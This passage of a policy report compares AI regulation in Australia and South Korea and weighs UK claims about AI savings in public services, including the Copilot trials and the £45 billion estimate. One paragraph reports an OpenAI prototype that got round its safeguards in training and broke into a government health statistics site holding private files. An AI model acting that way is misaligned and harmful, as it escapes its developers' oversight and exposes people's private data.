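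The 2026–27 budget, released the following May, cut public service spending by A$2.7 billion, according to Mallesons' *Australian Federal Budget 2026-27* (2026), and it funded AI trials in several agencies. The government expects one of these trials, if it succeeds, to save A$340 million a year in "administrative costs and time savings", according to Michael West Media's *Canberra embraces AI data crunch for medicines to tax*. This phrase combines cashable savings with time savings. Neither account links the A$2.7 billion cut to AI.

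Adoption also lagged behind funding. About six weeks before a June deadline, 37 of the 104 main government bodies had appointed the chief AI officer the plan required. The trial of the staff assistant had begun only in late April.

### The rules come back

Australia then changed direction again, under the same prime minister and industry minister. On 15 July 2026, Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI and created an Office of AI in his own department to design them. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called this a reversal of the move away from regulation. In the speech announcing the standards, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese argued that the response to AI had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and that a technology that affects every ministry needed one framework, as civil aviation had in the 1920s.

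Albanese's July announcement had little to do with severe risks. The most detailed rules were for data centres, whose owners would have to pay for new power supply and use water sparingly. On copyright, he promised artists control over the use of their work in AI training. The office's other job is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Later that month, ministers listed their safety priorities, including privacy, consumer law, and a duty on companies to design their services safely. The law firm Maddocks explains that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks such as misaligned or autonomous systems. The July priorities mostly concerned everyday harms.

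Binding rules on frontier developers followed in November, after a hacking incident. In June an OpenAI prototype had got round its safeguards during training and broken into a government health statistics website, reaching a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose heavy penalties. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six obligations. AI companies would have to:

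- maintain security controls through development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- let independent assessors examine their models
- publish and maintain their safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

These new duties would go into the standards bill, which the government plans to introduce in early 2027, so as of early December 2026 they did not bind any company. They would apply to frontier companies, whereas Husic's proposed guardrails covered high-risk AI across the economy, including a bank's lending software. The duties are closer to the binding rules that Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 for a handful of developers. Like Andy Burnham's four guardrails, they include no power to halt a release.

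The government was also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the idea but expected it would be hard to prove that a company was at fault or could have foreseen the harm. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thought enforcement would rely more on civil penalties, as in workplace safety law, which reserves criminal charges for reckless employers.

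The hack exposed a weakness in the Productivity Commission's test. The Commission wanted regulators to ask what extra harm AI adds in a particular use, but the OpenAI prototype was still in training and not yet in use. The harm came from the developer's own process, so rules for banks, hospitals or employers would not have applied. One can still defend the Commission's approach, because it allowed for new law where existing law was inadequate, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that the hack had revealed such a gap.

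Ayres presented the November rules as a continuation of the national plan. He had some basis for this, since the government had promised in the plan that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed. But the plan had also treated existing law as good enough to start with, and eleven months later the government had decided that it was not.

### What the two countries can rule out

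South Korea changed government without retreating from safety, and Australia retreated without changing government. A new government is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a retreat. But one country of each kind cannot refute the more plausible claim that a new government makes a retreat more likely.

The cases are more useful for judging the three explanations. Lee had strong reasons to distance himself from Yoon, who was disgraced by his declaration of martial law, yet Lee carried out the AI law passed in Yoon's time. New leaders evidently don't attack everything they inherit. This is a weak test, though, because Lee's own party had voted for the Act and he could hardly present it as Yoon's. If Yoon had imposed the same duties by decree, Lee might have revoked them, as Donald Trump revoked Biden's.

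A change of minister fits Australia's first policy shift better than a change of party does. Ayres may have felt as little attachment to Husic's guardrails as British ministers felt to their predecessors' agencies. But Chalmers had commissioned the productivity inquiry while Husic was still in office, and the guardrails might have been dropped under Husic too. The second shift happened without a new minister, so a change of personnel cannot explain it.

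Neither government saw cutting safety rules as a way to save public money. Lee was increasing spending on almost everything. In Australia, the guardrails would have cost companies far more than the Treasury, and the case against them was about growth in the whole economy. The two motives, growth and saving money, are easy to confuse because both are called "productivity", but a finance minister who wants growth, unlike one who wants savings, may be willing to spend more on AI. In Australia, the wish to save money affected only how ministers described AI adoption, and only from 2026.

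Outside events best explain Australia's November rules, but not its July standards, which it set before the government knew about the hack. Local anger over data centres, energy bills and copyright more likely led to the July standards. Both countries faced the same technology, so it cannot explain why South Korea passed its law in December 2024 while Australia dropped its proposed rules a year later.

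Comparing South Korea and Australia cannot settle how much elections change AI policy, and the small number of cases is only one reason. Adoption grew in both countries, as it did in Britain, the United States and Canada, so none of them can serve as a no-growth baseline for measuring the effect of an election. The two countries are also not independent of each other or of the United States. Both are American allies that joined the same network of safety institutes, and the Australian government was preparing a technology deal with the United States when it dropped the guardrails. Their interests also differ in ways that could matter more than who governs. South Korea has its own chipmakers and AI developers to promote, while Australia mostly offers land, sunlight and a stable legal system to other countries' companies.

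The most useful comparison for Australia is with the government it would have had if the opposition had won the election. Opposition leader Angus Taylor dismissed the new Office of AI as "more bureaucracy", SBS reported. An opposition-led government might have dropped the guardrails just as quickly in 2025 and been slower to bring rules back. It would also have been more willing to present AI as a way to employ fewer public servants.

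## How much AI has saved in public services

In most of the countries compared here, ministers hoped that AI in public services would free staff time, save money or both. British ministers gave the largest figure, £45 billion a year, and officials there have run several trials that can be used to judge it. Staff in the largest trial believed an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Officials did not design the trials to test whether spending fell as a result.

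### Where the £45 billion comes from

Peter Kyle announced the £45 billion figure in January 2025 and called it a "jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. The figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which drew on a survey of more than 500 leaders in 120 public bodies. The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right* credits the consultancy Bain & Co. with the work. The review puts the possible gain at 4–7% of public spending if public services reach their "full potential digitisation". The £45 billion is therefore an estimate of a possible gain, which no department has promised to deliver.

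The review did not explain the calculation, so MPs and peers spent months asking for it. In April 2025 a minister broke the sum into three parts, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025):

- £36 billion from automating routine tasks
- £6 billion from using digital checks to reduce fraud
- £4 billion from moving services online

(These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

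The £36 billion figure came from an internal study by one of the government's digital teams. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the study covered central government, the NHS and the police, and that officials had scaled up the result to the whole public sector. The April answer mentions only the civil service as the starting point. Office work is easier to automate than nursing or policing, so an estimate that starts from civil servants needs much more extrapolation to cover the whole public sector. Clark also described £36 billion as the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion. The higher figure would bring the total to £82 billion, or about 7% of public spending, which probably explains the range in the review.

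Most of the estimate depends on one assumption about automation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told a hearing in October 2025 that DSIT had assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated. The technology site Fudzilla quotes the department as also including 10% of non-routine tasks. Officials classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior civil servants, as routine, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. On these figures, about two-thirds of an administrative assistant's job could be automated.

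Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the committee that he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government knew either. His objection is fair, because answering a call about a benefit payment stops being routine if the caller turns out to be homeless, and a job description doesn't show how often that happens.

Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's Incubator for AI, was less critical of the method. She called it "perfectly good" but also "a guess", because such gains are hard to measure. She thought some of the savings would be easy to make, but much of the rest would have to come from many smaller projects that might take a year and a half to save 1%, using people who could be doing something else. She did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been saved.

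### How much of it depends on AI

The three-part breakdown does not separate AI from ordinary software. Moving services online needs little AI, and the £36 billion covers simpler procedures and older kinds of automation as well as AI.

There is still plenty of room to save money through ordinary digital improvements. Almost half of central government services still lacked a digital route when DSIT published its review. The tax authority was taking about 100,000 calls a day and the driver licensing agency was processing 45,000 letters. People could apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then had to retype the information into several old systems. Connecting those systems would remove the retyping without AI. Davies thought the biggest short-term gains might come from working wi-fi and laptops that do not take half an hour to start. Richard Pope, a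 former civil servant, worried that AI had become "synonymous with savings" in the government's thinking.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* estimates that AI alone could save £41 billion a year in staff time, excluding cases where the freed time would go to frontline workers such as nurses. This is close to the government's total, but partly by coincidence, since the government's figure includes fraud and online services and the institute's does not. The institute puts the cost at about £4 billion a year on average, for technology, better data, training and redundancy payments. The government said only that the investment would be substantial and that it was still working out the amount.

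### How much of it is cash

The minister who gave the breakdown in April 2025 expected "a sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable. A peer asked for the cash amount the following month, and Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) records the reply that details were in the review. Davies explained that the cash share is unlikely to be large because most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure, so saving £45 billion would need big cuts in staff or investment. He thought getting £45 billion worth of better services out of existing budgets was more achievable.

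The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* estimates the potential benefits of AI in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year. Of that, £1.1 billion, about 17%, is cost reduction and £5.2 billion is productivity gains. If the same share applied to the £36 billion, roughly £6 billion would be cash savings, though the NHS and the police may well differ from the civil service.

The framework's estimate is also uncertain. Officials had a language model read 200,000 civil service job descriptions, which list duties but don't record how people spend their day. They also equate the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. The hours may be weekly, which would make each worth a more believable £19.

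The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the 2025 spending review because it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of public spending, said in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Under the review, departments planned almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in delivering services by 2028–29, including £9 billion from the NHS, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body. Davies put the total in the published departmental plans at £8–9 billion, and said that about three-quarters of the plans mentioned AI but gave little detail on what any single project would save.

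In June 2026 MPs examined the subject again in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The summary in Beyond The Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists four barriers to digital government. The first is hype, and the summary gives the £45 billion figure as an example of an unsupported claim. Londonwide LMCs' *Parliamentary reports on frailty and the role of technology*, written for London's family doctors, adds that the committee wanted technology to be chosen on the basis of clear results for public services. The government's reply was due on 20 July, the day Andy Burnham abolished DSIT.

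### Twenty thousand civil servants and 26 minutes

The best-known British evidence comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams that drafts text, summarises documents and searches a user's files. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 20,000 staff in twelve organisations had licences from October to December 2024. Towards the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

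That comes to about 13 days over a working year. More than a third of respondents reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17% noticed no clear saving. Drafting documents saved the most time, at 24 minutes. About 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot. People with dyslexia and dyspraxia were among the most enthusiastic. Policy staff found that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly.

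Ministers told Parliament that the trial had "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). The Government Digital Service cautioned that the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consider other research on how reliable such figures are.

The average saving of 26 minutes had at least three problems. First, the survey's scale gave staff no way to say that Copilot had wasted their time. Second, people who didn't use Copilot seem to have been underrepresented. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas usage data showed that around a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those people saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents, the average for all licence holders would drop to about 21 minutes. Third, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same staff would have done without Copilot. However,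 counting the top band as 60 minutes may have made the average too low, since some people may have saved more.

Even if the 26-minute figure is accurate, it is about 6% of a working day. The £6.3 billion estimate for the civil service implies a gain five times as large, around 30% of the salary bill.

### What one department found when it looked closer

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 70% of its participants volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. For a week in November they kept diaries, listing each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. Around 300 people, or 32%, returned a diary and recorded 1,424 tasks in total.

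In the diary study, analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because Copilot was there. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Scheduling lost 0.6 hours per task, though the department had data on only 14 scheduling tasks. In the government-wide survey, communication tasks such as scheduling meetings appeared to save nine minutes. One would expect such a difference, because that survey could not record losses.

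Across all tasks, though, the diaries give nearly the same saving as the larger trial, which also asked staff. Multiplying the department's average saving for each kind of task by the number of those tasks gives a total of about 610 hours for the week, or roughly 25 minutes per respondent per working day.

The department then checked some of the claims by watching people work. Six Copilot users and five non-users did assigned tasks, which assessors scored from 1 to 5.

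| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions, and some may have been better at Excel than others. But the results for summaries are encouraging, as Copilot users produced them faster and more accurately. Their slides took eight minutes less to make but were full of mistakes, and correcting them will use up the time saved. In their diaries, staff estimated that Copilot had saved them more than half an hour per data analysis task, but the observed users were slower and less accurate than their colleagues.

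The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and non-users it interviewed had not noticed colleagues with Copilot getting more done. The department said that productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it, so some newspapers went too far in concluding that Copilot does not work. Some participants spent the saved time on more strategic work and others on training. Others took a lunchtime walk, which may have been good for them but would not shorten queues or reduce budgets.

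### Why a comparison group matters

People who report a time saving have to estimate how long the task would have taken without the tool, and they rarely time their own work. Those who like a tool may remember the quick successes better than the failed prompts. They may also have a reason to overstate the saving. Most users in both studies were pleased with Copilot, and those at the business department would lose it when the pilot ended.

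Computer logs can at least show how much people used Copilot. At the business department, 30% of licence holders used it on an average working day, with an average of just over one action per person per day. In the government-wide survey, 39% of respondents said they used it several times a day. The figures cover different groups, so they need not match, but keen users were probably more likely to answer surveys.

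A comparison group helps show whether staff would have become faster without a paid licence, through practice or a quiet month. Whoever pays for the licence also needs to know what it adds to the tools staff already have, since people without one may have another AI tool. Participants at the business department also had Copilot Chat, a separate chatbot, and some confused it with the licensed tool.

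The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a stronger design for its trial, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* used interviews, statistical methods and surveys of 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it. The researchers also collected data on job roles and experience with AI, which helps them compare similar staff. But staff reported the outcomes themselves, so the comparison group cannot correct for errors in how people judge their own speed. The Australian government published data tables with its *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Outsiders can use them to check the arithmetic, but not whether staff judged their time correctly.

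The business department gave about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have run a better test by comparing them with similar staff who were not chosen, using records such as the number of cases closed or the time taken to answer letters. Instead, it mainly tested whether the chosen staff were as satisfied as the volunteers. The approach AISI takes in its human uplift studies would also work for measuring how much a model helps a benefits office.

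### From minutes to money

In March 2026 Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, asked how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes. In his letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he also raised what he called bigger questions about how the time saved would benefit the public sector and whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, security and maintenance.

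If AI saved an official 26 minutes a day, it would free about 95 hours over a year of 220 working days. At a cost to the employer of £30 an hour, that time would be worth about £2,860. In an office of 1,000 people, the freed hours would equal about 58 full-time posts, worth about £2.9 million.

Suppose each licence costs £300 a year and training costs £200 per person in the first year. The office spends £500,000 that year whatever happens, and any further effect on its budget depends on how managers use the hours saved.

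| Managers' decision | Saved on salaries | Licences and training | Total spending in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every post | £0 | £0.50 million | Rises by £0.50 million |
| Leave 15 posts unfilled | £0.73 million | £0.50 million | Falls by £0.23 million |
| Leave 58 posts unfilled | £2.83 million | £0.50 million | Falls by £2.33 million |

In the first case the government spends more than before, though the tool may still be worth buying if the public gets quicker or better service. The office breaks even when it turns about 17% of the freed hours into lower spending. Officials counted the same share of the civil service estimate as cost reduction. The match is a coincidence, because the costs in the example are assumed, but it shows how easily the price of a tool could use up all the cash it saves.

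Managers will find it hard to turn the saved hours into lower spending. Mark Carney's government in Canada avoided this problem by cutting departments' budgets first. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes a day free up roughly one job's worth of time, but all seventeen are still needed. A manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled, reduce overtime or end a contract. Contracts may be the easiest to cut in digital work, where a contractor costs on average three times as much as a permanent employee and gets no redundancy pay. Public sector software engineers in a trial of AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. That figure is also self-reported, but it is the largest reported saving, and it comes from a profession that relies heavily on contractors.

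The UK government has a history of leaving costs out of its savings claims. The Cabinet Office claimed £4.3 billion in gross benefits from a non-AI programme to get departments to share back-office services. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported expected benefits of £1 billion after costs, according to Beyond The Vote's *Government shared services* (2026).

### Old systems and missing data

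An AI assistant can only use information it can access. In its 2025 review, DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems were out of date, up from 26% a year earlier. Across police forces and NHS trusts, the share ranged from 10% to 70%. About 70% of the leaders who answered the survey said their organisation's data was badly coordinated and gave them no single reliable version of the facts.

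Poor record-keeping also creates risks that mattered little before. Copilot can search any file its user has permission to open. If somebody set those permissions carelessly years ago, a confidential file that nobody would have found by chance may now turn up in an answer. The Government Digital Service advised organisations to put their records in order.

Nobody has a full list of the old systems. Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, told the Public Accounts Committee in February 2026 that the existing data covered only departments and their agencies, and that nobody had updated it during 2025 (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)). In May, he said the data could not show which systems to replace first, partly because the worst-rated systems were not necessarily the ones causing the most inefficiency (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation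 and Technology* (2026)). Work on measuring the problem was delayed until autumn 2026, and four other recommendations on AI were also delayed. Mian blamed tight resources and reorganisation (Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)).

In *Government services*, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee feared that departments would miss the full benefits of AI. They also criticised the lack of senior officials with authority over a whole service from start to finish. Without such a person, each team improves its own step. One team might use AI to read application forms in seconds, but the applicant would notice no difference if the next team still took six weeks.

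The same problem helps explain why pilots do not spread. West Midlands Police used AI to respond to non-urgent calls and shared its method with other forces, but DSIT described this as the exception. Most public bodies build or buy their own systems, even for common needs. In 2021, for example, government services had 44 different accounts and ways for people to prove their identity.

Departments also find it easier to get funds for building something new than for running and improving it, but AI tools are mostly subscriptions that they have to pay for every year. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted running costs to rise from less than half of digital spending to 75% by the end of the spending review period.

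### Counting use and measuring benefit

Governments find it easier to count AI tools than to measure what the tools achieve, as with the American inventory of AI uses. The NHS figure, that a third of chest X-rays involve AI, is also a count. It is good evidence that a pilot can spread through a health service when central money pays for it. Measuring the benefit would require comparing hospitals with and without the software on how soon patients got a diagnosis, how many cancers doctors missed, and how many hours radiologists worked. A tool that raises many false alarms could increase the counts of AI use and also make patients wait longer.

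In its progress report of January 2026, the UK Government claimed that AI was halving treatment times for stroke. Treatment time is the right kind of measure because brain tissue dies while patients wait. But the report does not specify which hospitals the figure comes from or what else changed there at the same time. For planning decisions, it gives only a target of halving the time that the simplest applications take.

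Savings figures can also leave out losses that mistakes cause other people. At the business department, 22% of diary respondents had caught Copilot presenting false information as fact, and some users admitted that they did not check everything. A mistake does little harm in an internal email, but much more when the government automates decisions about people's money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple data matching and no generative AI, was supposed to save public money, but the government ended up repaying what it had wrongly demanded. The Copilot trials dealt mostly with drafting, summarising and meetings, so they do not show how safe it would be to automate benefit decisions.

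### Better tools, and little newer evidence

The British Copilot trials tested the assistant as it was in late 2024 and early 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Today's tools would probably do better on the slides and spreadsheets that Copilot handled badly, and they can take on longer pieces of work with less supervision. The trial results are therefore a poor guide to what AI could save now. They are more useful for identifying obstacles to savings, because even with a stronger model, a department still has to connect its databases and decide which posts to leave empty.

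The newer figures cover more people but are no more rigorous. The annual survey of civil servants first asked about AI in autumn 2025. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported that a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The average in the Copilot trial was more than two hours a week. Everyone in the trial had a licence, whereas the survey also covered staff with no AI tool or no use for one, so the survey gives a better picture of AI's effect on the civil service as a whole.

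The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, gives no figure for savings. More than a year after Kyle announced the expected savings, officials were still setting up measures to show whether productivity had improved. They promised to publish the first of these in the next report.
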